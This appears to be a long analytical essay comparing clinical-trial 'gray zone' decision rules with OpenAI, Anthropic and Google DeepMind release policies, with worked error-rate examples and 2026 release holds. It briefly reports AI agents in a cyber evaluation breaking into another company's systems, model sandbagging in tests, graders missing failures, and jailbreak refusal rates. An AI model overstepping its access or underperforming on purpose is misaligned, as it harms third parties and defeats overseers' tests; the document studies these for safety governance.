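The gray-zone error rate covers only the quantity the trial measured. If a drug shrinks tumors but damages the heart, the team may be right to stop after a gray result, yet the formula counts this as a false stop. Wilson and colleagues conclude that a gray zone can let other evidence and other people inform the decision, if the larger sample seems worth it.

Adding a gray zone to a trial sometimes takes only a few more patients. Dehbi and Hackshaw discuss InterAACT, a trial comparing two chemotherapy combinations for anal cancer. With 36 patients per group, it had an 80% chance of picking the better combination if the true response rates were 40% and 50%. About 38 per group would have been enough to let the researchers choose on other grounds whenever the observed rates were within 5 percentage points of each other.

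It also helps to specify the other grounds in advance. Under the protocol of COSMIC, a leukemia trial that Dehbi and Hackshaw describe, a difference of fewer than three responders was "statistically ambiguous", and the researchers would then use alternative criteria, which the protocol did not specify. The protocol of NEOSCOPE, an esophageal cancer trial, had specific rules based on survival and toxicity. Only NEOSCOPE's protocol lets an outsider check how the researchers resolved a close result. Having specific rules doesn't guarantee a low η, though, since side effects may be unrelated to which treatment works better.

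Dehbi, Devlins and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Size Calculation in Dose Optimization Trials*, apply the same idea to trials that test whether a lower dose is good enough. They would allow slightly shorter survival on the lower dose, but would then also consider side effects, quality of life and other measures named beforehand. Their example is PROSELICA, a trial of two doses of a prostate cancer drug. Median survival was 13.4 months on the lower dose and 14.5 on the higher one, and this 1.1-month gap was within the 1.5 months they would allow. The trial's secondary measures favored the higher dose overall, so under their approach the lower dose would have passed on survival but could still have lost to the higher dose on the other measures.

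A team can also resolve a gray result by collecting more data. *A Practical Guide to Optimal Adaptive Two‐Stage Designs for Various Endpoint Types* describes such a plan for GRAPHITE, a trial of a drug meant to prevent a complication of stem cell transplants. After 45 events, the researchers would calculate the trial's chance of success given the results so far. They would stop if the chance was below 10% and continue as planned if it was between 10% and 50%. If it was between 50% and 90%, the "promising zone", they would reconsider the sample size and could enlarge the trial.

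In Shan's example, suppose the 64-event trial collected another 64 events after every gray result and then applied a single cut-off of 0.806 to all 128. By the bell-curve formula, the final decision after a gray result would be wrong about 19% of the time, so each full error rate would be about 17%. If the drug was either useless or as good as hoped, only one trial in ten would need the extra events, so the average would be about 70 events. A trial with one cut-off and no extension needs 79 events to achieve the same error rates.

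## What middle outcomes do AI developers' own rules contain?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a policy for testing frontier models for dangerous abilities and responding when they find them. All three companies allow for unclear evidence but handle it mostly through judgment. None gives the kind of numbers that Shan or Wilson and colleagues require, such as the chance that an unclear result leads to a wrong decision.

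METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve frontier AI safety policies in 2025. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features the policies share, including conditions for halting development, tests that do not underestimate a model's capabilities, and some form of oversight. It does not list a rule for unclear results.

### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

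The framework is in its second version, dated April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI promised changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that a rewrite was in progress. Version 2 still seems to be in force as of December. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no successor among its posts from October 7 to November 9, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still uses the framework's categories and levels.

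OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of ability. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if, without human help, it can find and build working attacks on previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". The High threshold includes automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, so the line between the two levels depends partly on what "reasonably" means. OpenAI also doesn't say how many systems count as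 "many".

Some thresholds contain numbers. One test for Critical self-improvement is whether a model lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. But OpenAI calls this a "lagging indicator", since nobody can observe it until the acceleration has lasted some time.

For decisions before release, OpenAI relies on automated tests called scalable evaluations. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. The framework does not list these scores.

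The results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The SAG can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it hasn't, or recommend a "deep dive" if it needs more evidence. A deep dive might include expert consultations, laboratory studies or testing by outsiders.

OpenAI's deep dive is an explicit middle outcome, but no range of scores defines it. The automated tests have only one cut-off (a clinical-trial term that OpenAI does not use). If a model scores below it, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) may conclude that the model is not dangerous at the capability level being tested. If the model scores above it, the model is under suspicion, but there is no second cut-off above which it is found dangerous. The SAG decides that by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so it can ask for a deep dive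 after almost any score.

### The "cannot rule out" standard

Under a "cannot rule out" standard, a developer treats an unclear capability result as if the model had crossed the threshold. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had not found that Astra was Critical, but it tightened security and scaled up safeguard testing.

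Version 2 of OpenAI's framework does not contain the phrase "cannot rule out". Two provisions come closest. Models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical also need extra safeguards during development. If a model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards before any formal finding. Neither provision covers every unclear result.

Anthropic had earlier made the standard a written rule in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Staff had to show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold. If they could not, the company would act as though the model had crossed it.

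The standard starts from the assumption that the model is dangerous, and the tests have to provide enough evidence to reject it. This reverses the usual burden of proof. In a drug trial, for example, researchers start from the assumption that the drug doesn't work.

How hard that is depends on the amount of testing. If a model fails all ten attempts to break into a hardened system, testers can rule out only success rates above about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level, because a model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. After 60 straight failures, they can rule out rates above about 5%, and after 300, above about 1%. Whether 60 attempts are enough depends on what success rate would be dangerous, which OpenAI does not specify.

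These figures also assume that the testers get as much out of the model as an attacker would. OpenAI regards any one-time test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people keep finding better tools and prompts. It also considers sandbagging, where a model performs worse in tests than in real use. One of its proposed responses is to use "a conservative upper bound" on what the model could do. This resembles a statistical confidence limit, but OpenAI gives no method for calculating it.

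Treating every unclear result as a threshold crossing removes the gray zone from the capability judgment. Fewer dangerous models then pass as safe, but more safe models get restrictions they don't need. The team in Shan's 64-event trial faced the same trade-off when it resolved every gray result in one direction.

At the High level, a needless restriction often does less harm than wrongly stopping a drug trial, because the developer can still release the model with stronger safeguards. But at the Critical level, version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework does not contain such a standard, so under a strict reading, an unclear Critical result would stop development. In its August 7 announcement, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not yet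 meet its strengthened security requirements.

### Whether the safeguards are good enough

Once a model counts as dangerous, OpenAI has to decide separately whether its safeguards are good enough for release, so a dangerous model can still qualify. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) reported that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

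OpenAI puts its evidence about safeguards in a Safeguards Report. It lists three claims that could support a release despite the risk of malicious users: the model refuses harmful requests even when people try to trick it (robustness), monitoring catches misuse before it does too much damage, or the people with access are trustworthy enough. For each safeguard, OpenAI promises to choose a measure of how well it works and an "efficacy threshold". Possible measures include how often expert attackers get past the safeguard and how long the company takes to fix a known weakness.

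A separate set of claims covers the risk that a model causes harm without a malicious user. OpenAI might argue that the model can't act on its own for long enough to cause the harm, that it reliably follows instructions, or that monitors would stop it. A deployment could therefore have strong evidence that it is protected against misuse but weak evidence about the model's own behavior. OpenAI gives no formula for combining the two kinds of evidence.

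The SAG again has three options:

- It can be confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and recommend release.
- It can request further evaluation of how well the safeguards work.
- It can find them insufficient, and recommend better safeguards or different conditions of release.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows a deep dive when judging capabilities and further evaluation when judging safeguards, so both judgments have an explicit middle outcome. Only further evaluation has a clear default. OpenAI says it won't release a High or Critical model until the safeguards are sufficient, so a request for further evaluation should put the release on hold. The framework doesn't say what happens to the model during a deep dive. The "cannot rule out" standard fills this gap by requiring the developer to assume the model has the dangerous capability.

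In practice, a developer following this standard no longer has to know exactly how dangerous the model is, but does have to know how well the safeguards work against the danger it may pose.

A restricted release fits the third option best. If the safeguards are too weak for the general public, the SAG could recommend giving the model only to users whom OpenAI has reason to trust. This rules out a general release but allows a smaller one, and the evidence behind the decision may be entirely clear.

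"Sufficiently minimize" is the weakest part of the rule. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on version 2, objects that the safeguard sections generally do not mention a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The commentary is right that the framework sets no maximum acceptable risk. The efficacy thresholds could have made up for this, but OpenAI leaves them to be chosen for each deployment. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for an earlier model, but did not report what score would have been too low.

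OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Trial designers sometimes use a competitor to set their standard too, as Frewer and colleagues did when they based the lower reference value on a mildly effective rival drug. But they fixed that value before the trial, while OpenAI's clause can apply after the test results are in.

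### Who recommends and who decides at OpenAI

The SAG has three options to choose from, but it only makes a recommendation. OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision, which the rule describes as having two options. This role includes "accepting any residual risks and making deployment go/no-go decisions".

Leadership also appoints the SAG's members, who serve one-year terms that leadership can renew, and its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. Leadership can act without the SAG's participation, so the SAG cannot block a release by delaying its advice, and OpenAI explicitly rules out such a "filibuster".

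The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review leadership's decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. The board is the only body in the framework that can overrule the chief executive on a release, but the framework doesn't require its approval before a release.

Outside experts have a smaller role. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) may ask for independent opinions, and OpenAI will work with outside testers when it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and such testing is "available and feasible". Employees can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning after a major release, with redactions where needed.

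There is also some doubt about the staff behind the SAG's advice. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists. The SAG is a separate body, but the quality of its judgments depends on the reports it receives.

What Wilson and colleagues call the gray-zone error rate, η, depends on the SAG, which decides whether evidence is unclear, and on leadership, which decides what to do about it. Neither its size nor its direction is known, and leadership has commercial reasons to favor release.

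### Anthropic's move from thresholds to arguments

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was closer to a fixed rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 2.2 kept the basic promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

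Version 3.0 replaced that structure in February 2026 and dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. The version in force in December, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8. It is organized around recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of Anthropic's own safety goals, and Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the danger from its models. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

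Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates the new approach. Its argument about the danger that a model pursues harmful aims of its own rests on eight numbered claims. Anthropic considers unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" in the models covered, but for one supporting claim, about the training of those models, it goes only as far as "somewhat unlikely". The report then lists reasons the argument might fail, such as models recognizing tests more often than Anthropic believes, and gives an overall assessment of risk.

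This describes uncertainty more informatively than a pass or a fail, because a reader can see which claim is weak and how much depends on it. But a term like "somewhat unlikely" still leaves someone to judge whether an argument with a weak claim is good enough to go ahead, whereas under version 2.2, failing to show that a model was below the threshold had a fixed consequence.

Anthropic still has capability thresholds, and the August report includes updated ones for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Changing a threshold between reports makes their verdicts harder to compare, even if the new definition is better.

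thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the new policy's "fundamental design principle". The main counterweight is outside review. Since version 3.2, Anthropic has authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in who sits on the company's board, to request external review of Risk Reports. The Trust also approves the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. A review of this kind could help to resolve unclear evidence, but it examines a report on risk, which may cover several models, and need not come before a particular release.

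### Google DeepMind's early warning

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, one of the twelve policies that METR lists, includes something like a lower cut-off. The 2025 versions define Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. They also set "alert thresholds" on the company's early-warning tests, meant to flag a model that may reach such a level before the next round of testing.

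A model that has passed an alert threshold but may not yet have reached a Critical Capability Level is in something like a gray zone. The company then assesses how close the model is to that level and draws up a response plan, which internal governance bodies review. The zone is meant to buy time. Its lower edge is measured, but its upper edge, like OpenAI's, is only described in words, and the contents of the response plan depend on the case.

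An early warning also differs from a clinical gray zone because the model can change after it is tested. A drug doesn't become more effective between phase II and phase III, but a developer may keep training its model or give it better tools. Even when an alert is correct about the model's current abilities, the developer may therefore need to act because those abilities could improve in the next few months.

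### What is missing

The table compares these policies with the parts of a three-outcome rule. The comparison is an inference, because none of the companies presents its policy as such a rule.

| Part of the rule | OpenAI: capabilities | OpenAI: safeguards | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical cut-offs | One per automated test, figures not in the framework | Efficacy thresholds, figures not in the framework | Capability thresholds, with overall risk argued in words | Alert thresholds, figures not in the framework |
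| Stated error rates | None | None | None; likelihoods in words | None |
| Defined middle action | Deep dive | Further evaluation | None tied to a test score; outside review is closest | Response plan |
| Exit rule | None | None | None for a hold | None |
| Named decider | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive or designee | Company leadership; the Trust can request outside review | Internal governance bodies |

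None of the columns includes error rates. OpenAI aims for tests with "high precision and high recall", meaning that most of the models the tests flag are dangerous and that the tests flag most of the dangerous models. But it gives no figure for either, and one would be hard to estimate because so few models have ever reached a Critical threshold.

The missing cut-offs are a smaller gap than they seem, because OpenAI chooses its indicative thresholds in advance, so someone at the company has numbers for them. Publishing those numbers before each round of tests would let outsiders check whether the Safety Advisory Group followed them, although it might also help people train models to score just below them.

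The lack of an exit rule is the most important omission in practice. OpenAI sets no deadline for a deep dive or a further evaluation, and doesn't specify what happens if the new evidence is also unclear. The framework would allow the SAG to ask for more evidence, or leadership to accept the remaining risk and release the model. Clinical protocols can be just as vague, as with COSMIC's unspecified "alternative criteria", but a trial has a limited number of patients and eventually has to report a result.

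OpenAI has a much tighter rule for a smaller decision, whether to pause an activity during training or testing. *Pacing model development* describes an automated monitor that can flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary and alert the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule has a deadline, a named group of deciders and a default for when the evidence stays unclear, and no release decision in the framework has all three.

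## What would a three-outcome release rule look like, and what does it predict?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't publish the numbers that a three-outcome rule needs, so the example rule below uses invented ones. No developer uses this rule, and other numbers would be just as defensible.

A developer gives an AI agent 500 independent test tasks, such as fixing a bug or updating a customer's record. The agent fails a task if it takes an unauthorized action, such as opening files it has no permission to read. A true failure rate of 0.1% is acceptable and 1% is unacceptable. The developer releases the model after zero or one failure, doesn't release it after five or more, and treats two to four as the gray zone.

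The number of failures roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which is commonly used for counts of rare, independent events. The chance of exactly k failures is e⁻ᵐ · mᵏ / k!, where m is the expected number. In 500 tasks, an acceptable model averages 0.5 failures and an unacceptable one averages 5. The unacceptable model has a 0.67% chance of no failures and a 3.37% chance of one, so its chance of immediate release is 4.0%.

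| True failure rate | Release (0–1 failures) | Gray zone (2–4) | No release (5 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (acceptable) | 91.0% | 9.0% | 0.02% |
| 0.5% (in between) | 28.7% | 60.4% | 10.9% |
| 1% (unacceptable) | 4.0% | 40.0% | 56.0% |

This gray zone catches most middling models, whereas the gray zone in the 27-patient cancer trial did not catch most middling drugs. But it also catches 40% of the unacceptable models, so the rule's results depend heavily on what the developer does with models in the gray zone.

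As in the cancer trial, a gray result favors stopping. Here it is more than four times as likely from an unacceptable model as from an acceptable one, mostly because of the higher failure counts in the gray zone. Two failures are about equally likely from either model (8.4% for the unacceptable one and 7.6% for the acceptable one), but four failures are about 110 times as likely from the unacceptable one.

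### What follows a gray result

The next table adds the later mistakes to the immediate ones, using the formula for full error rates that Wilson and colleagues applied to pilot trials.

| After a gray result | Unacceptable model released | Acceptable model not released |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer errs one time in ten | 8.0% | 0.9% |
| Coin toss | 24.0% | 4.5% |
| Always release | 44.0% | 0.02% |
| Never release | 4.0% | 9.0% |
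| Fresh 500-task test, repeated until the result is clear | 6.7% | 0.02% |
| 500 more tasks added to the first 500; release at four failures or fewer in total | 5.8% | 0.3% |

With the same cut-offs and the same 500 tasks, the chance of releasing an unacceptable model ranges from 4% to 44%, depending on how the developer resolves gray results.

Never releasing a model after a gray result gives the fewest false go decisions, but it makes the gray zone pointless because the rule then has a single cut-off at one failure. It also blocks 9% of acceptable models. Running a fresh test after a gray result allows nearly all of those models to be released and raises the false-go rate by less than three percentage points. This requires more testing, on average about 830 tasks for an unacceptable model and 550 for an acceptable one.

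Combining the results from both batches of tasks lets fewer unacceptable models through than judging the second batch alone, because it keeps the evidence that made the first result doubtful. The developer can combine them only if the model hasn't changed between batches.

### Trying again after a no-go

Suppose the developer also retests after a no-go, each time changing the model in a way that leaves the true failure rate at 1%. Each new test still has a 4.0% chance of ending in release. The chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.9596³, or 11.6%, over three tests, and it rises above one in three after ten tests and above one in two after 17. If the developer never gives up, it will eventually release the model, after about 25 tests on average.

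The last test in such a series would show zero or one failure in 500 tasks, as a good model's test would. An outsider can't interpret that result without knowing how many tests came before it.

A related problem arises when AI agents rewrite their own prompts, memory or tools and someone has to decide which changes to keep. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes freezing each changed version before testing it on fresh tasks. If developers use the results to modify that version, they need new tasks for the next test.

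Lonkar also sets one limit on the chance of ever accepting a bad version and divides it among all the tests, however many there are. The jth test's share is proportional to 1/j², so the shares add up to no more than the limit even if testing never ends. The count j does not restart after a rejection.

With a total limit of 5%, this division allows the 500-task rule a false-go chance of 3.0% on the first test, 0.76% on the second and 0.34% on the third. If the developer still releases a model only if it fails at most one task, the three tests need about 535, 700 and 790 tasks. Even with endless retesting, an unacceptable model would then have at most a 5% chance of release. The longer tests are also harder for acceptable models, which pass the 790-task test at the first attempt only 81% of the time.

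Lonkar is also concerned that the AI system developers often use to grade test runs can miss failures. If the grader misses half of them, a model with a 1% failure rate appears to have a 0.5% rate, and its chance of immediate release rises from 4% to 29%. Lonkar proposes scoring a separate sample for each version with a more trusted procedure, estimating how much the usual grader understates the failure rate, and correcting for that.

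In Lonkar's simulation of 3,000 series of ten versions each, when the grader strongly inflated scores, the uncorrected rule accepted at least one harmful version in 2,997 series, and the corrected rule accepted none. But with 5,000 tests per version and measure, the corrected rule accepted only 66% of the beneficial versions, and it needed 20,000 tests to accept them all. The simulation used artificial scores rather than real agents, so it shows that the arithmetic works but not how much real graders inflate scores.

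### Has anyone proposed such a rule?

Two published proposals use three-outcome tests to decide whether to deploy changes to AI agents, but none of the proposals below for releasing frontier models has two numerical cut-offs with stated error rates.

Under Lonkar's rule, one of the two, developers accept a new version, reject it or call the result inconclusive. After an inconclusive result, the old version stays in use, and the developers may collect more data only if they had planned to or if their statistical method allows for repeated looks at the data. An accepted version first goes through a limited rollout, with stopping conditions fixed in advance and a named person who can stop it. For a new frontier model, the equivalent default after an inconclusive result would be not to release it.

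The other is *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a tool for checking whether an agent has become worse after an update. The agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its success rate is at or above a threshold, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Any other result is inconclusive. With a threshold of 85%, the result for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs, but the agent passes after 200. A pass leads to deployment if the tests also cover enough of the agent's behavior, a fail blocks deployment, and an inconclusive result goes to manual review.

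This rule has only one reference rate, which matters a lot when failures are rare. With a threshold of 99% success and 500 tasks, a model would pass with no failures, fail with ten or more, and be inconclusive with one to nine. A model that fails 1% of the time would get an inconclusive result 96% of the time, and an acceptable model would get one 39% of the time. Manual reviewers would therefore make nearly all the difficult decisions. Teams can also set the software to treat an inconclusive result as a warning. If they deployed despite the warning, they would release the model with the 1% failure rate about 97% of the time.

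Bhardwaj also uses a sequential test, a method devised by the statistician Abraham Wald that weighs the evidence after every run and stops once that evidence is strong enough. In the 500-task example, with both error rates limited to 5%, the developer would release a model after 326 tasks without a failure. Each failure would add about 255 tasks to that requirement, and a second failure within the first 185 tasks would mean no release. By Wald's approximations, testing would take about 390 tasks on average for an acceptable model and about 190 for an unacceptable one. The middle outcome is an instruction to continue testing, as at an interim analysis in a drug trial, so it becomes a gray zone only if the developer runs out of tasks.

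AgentAssay caps the number of runs, and Bhardwaj recommends 30 per scenario for ordinary software teams. That is enough to notice a large drop in quality. But a model with a 1% failure rate would pass all 30 runs 74% of the time, so 30 runs are too few to reliably detect rare, serious failures.

The nearest thing to a three-outcome rule for frontier models is the system of colored zones that Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for models that anyone can download. Green means full release, yellow means restricted or staged release, and red means that the developer suspends or postpones the release. In the yellow zone, the developer might give access to vetted researchers, or host the model on its own servers while it decides whether to publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Tse and colleagues want developers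 to choose the zone by weighing several factors holistically, and they give no probabilities of placing a model in the wrong zone.

Yellow also differs from gray because it stands for a risk that is tolerable with precautions, which a developer could measure precisely. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied an earlier version of the colors to 18 models. For biological and chemical risks, the lab could not rule out the yellow zone for most of the models, and the scheme has no color for a model that might be either green or yellow.

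*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) also has three outcomes: no extra restrictions, release with safeguards against dangerous uses, and no release. It addresses doubt more directly than the colored zones do, because under its rule a developer should not release a model with severe risks unless it can reduce them "with sufficiently high confidence". Unclear evidence about safeguards therefore counts against release, though the paper gives no number for "sufficiently high".

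Other writers borrow the phases of drug trials but not their decision rules, though a phased scheme still needs a rule for moving from one phase to the next. *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* (2021) proposes four phases for testing AI systems that defend computer networks. The phases start with small tests of the basic approach and end with monitored deployment, during which the operators can recall a faulty system. A column in Clinical Leader (2026) sets out four phases for AI in hospitals, and in the first the model doesn't influence patients' care. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, argues for more rigorous assessment of AI models along similar lines.

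The same goes for most proposals for staged release. According to the forum entry *staged release*, OpenAI used the term in 2019 when it released GPT-2 over nine months, starting with less powerful versions so it could notice problems before the full release. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends giving a model to trusted parties in stages, assessing the risk before each significant deployment, and being willing not to release it at all. *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, a 2026 forum post, would turn Anthropic's early-access program for its Mythos model into a standard release process.

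Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he calls for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for government power to block a model that presents unacceptable risks. These proposals include no middle outcome, so they leave open what a government should do when test results are unclear.

Critics have also noticed the missing numbers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI's plan for regulating frontier developers describes its legal structure in far more detail than its measurement methods and thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats how developers could apply their criteria for acceptable risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare them as an unsolved question.

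### Four predictions

The example and the work on clinical trials suggest four things about staged releases. These are inferences that none of the statisticians drew about AI.

**If holds always end in release, the lower standard is the real threshold.** A developer that releases after every gray result in the 500-task example is using a cut-off of four failures, even if its policy sets the cut-off at one. Holds that end in a withdrawn model, or in a release that stays narrower than the developer had planned, would be evidence against this.

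A few holds won't settle the matter, though. Suppose one model in ten is unacceptable. About a third of gray results would then come from unacceptable models. Reviewers who never made a mistake would still release five held models in a row 13% of the time, and ten in a row 2% of the time. An unbroken run of releases could also mean that the developer repaired every unacceptable model, so it matters whether anyone tested the repairs.

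**A hold helps only if it brings new information or a real change.** If a model fails three of 500 tasks in May, waiting until June adds nothing to that evidence. A developer that only waits should therefore decide no better at the end of the hold than at the start. This prediction would be wrong if models released after a hold that brought neither new information nor a real change caused clearly fewer incidents than models with similar test results that were released immediately.

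Waiting can also help because the world may become safer in the meantime. If software companies fix flaws in their products during the hold, a model that is good at finding flaws can do less damage afterwards. The developer may then be able to accept a higher failure rate, even though the model's own rate hasn't changed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that staged releases also leave more ways to respond if misuse or unexpected harm occurs.

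A restricted release gives the developer information only about the people who take part. If forty security firms used a model for two months without abusing it, the developer would learn a good deal about accidental failures but much less about what criminals could do with it.

**A fix needs its own test**, because the first 500 results came from the model before the fix. Suppose a fix has an even chance of reducing the failure rate from 1% to 0.1%, and otherwise does nothing. If the repaired model then passes a fresh test with zero or one failure, the chance that the fix worked rises from 50% to 96%. A fix that only halves the failure rate would most likely produce another gray result.

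Tse and colleagues similarly ask developers to retest the affected parts whenever they materially change the training, the tools or the form of release. The extra test would be a waste of time if untested fixes held up in use as often as tested ones. To check this, outsiders would need to know which fixes the developer tested and on which tasks, since a model can easily pass the tasks its developer used to repair it.

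**A wider gray zone requires more testing.** A cautious developer might release only after zero failures and refuse only after seven or more. With 500 tasks, an unacceptable model would then fall in the gray zone 76% of the time. If a coin toss settled those cases, the developer would release 38% of unacceptable models instead of 24%. It would need about 680 tasks to bring that rate back down to 24%.

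This prediction depends on how good the reviewers are. If they err only one time in ten, widening the gray zone raises the false-go rate only from 8.0% to 8.2%, but the developer has to review 39% of acceptable models instead of 9%. So if a developer began treating more results as unclear, did no extra testing and made no more mistakes than before, the most likely explanation would be that its reviewers had good evidence from somewhere other than the test.

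## What did developers do with unclear results in 2026?

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each cited safety as the reason for holding back a frontier model or giving it only to selected users. None of them appears to have set two cut-offs before testing, so these are gray-zone results only in a loose sense. Some of the holds followed a worrying test score, some followed doubts about safeguards, and one began before the model existed.

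### Claude Mythos: four months with selected partners

Anthropic had trained a Mythos-class model by February but did not release it to the public until June. Dario Amodei gave those dates only in October, in a post answering a list of complaints from the policy researcher Nathan Calvin. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports the four-month hold as part of Amodei's defense of the company's record. *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese account of the same post, reports that Anthropic held the model back because the defenses against cyber misuse were not ready, and gave it to a very small number of partners, who used it for defensive work.

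Everyone involved seems to have agreed that the model, whose early version Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview, was very good at hacking, so the doubt was about the safeguards. Anthropic alone decided when they were good enough, and it doesn't appear to have announced a standard beforehand.

Anthropic ended the hold in June by releasing what Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* describes as a safer version of Mythos. In the terms of a pilot trial, this was a go decision after a fix. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said at the time that the company was being "deliberately more conservative".

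Amodei also said the delay gave many companies a head start on AI with strong hacking abilities. That is plausible, but checking it would require counting the flaws that companies fixed in those four months and would otherwise have left open.

### Astra: 27 days from doubt to release

On August 6, after several days of internal tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day. The Critical threshold was more than a year old, but the framework defined it in words and gave no score. According to Axios, OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release. The administration was still working out how to evaluate new models, so OpenAI could decide how long to delay.

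OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success) on the models it meant to deploy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused development over safety.

OpenAI later wrote that the two-week pause came after the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into another company's systems. Axios also reports that, a few days before the Astra announcement, an OpenAI staff member told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". So the slowdown had already begun, and Astra's test results gave OpenAI a reason to extend it.

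OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. On August 18, it said it wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", meaning evidence that the model would behave as intended, but it did not say how much it needed or by when. It restarted the run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

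OpenAI used the time to find out how dangerous Astra was. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model builds attacks from known software flaws. A perfect score can't show how much more a model can do, and OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. All 20 had become public between June and August.

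On the new tasks, Astra took control of the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and turned an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control.

OpenAI's deep dive on Astra worked as intended. The company started with a result it could not interpret, collected a different kind of evidence, and 25 days later, on September 1, had a firm answer and rated Astra Critical.

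The evidence OpenAI gave for the rating came from its own evaluation. The benchmark results also come from Astra with the access OpenAI gives for defensive security work, not from the default version that most users get.

OpenAI's case for releasing Astra rested partly on its cyber jailbreak tests, which use tricks to get forbidden help. Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, eight attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success. OpenAI also has misuse classifiers and monitoring behind the refusals, so the true chance of a damaging attack is lower, but it did not give a figure for all the layers together.

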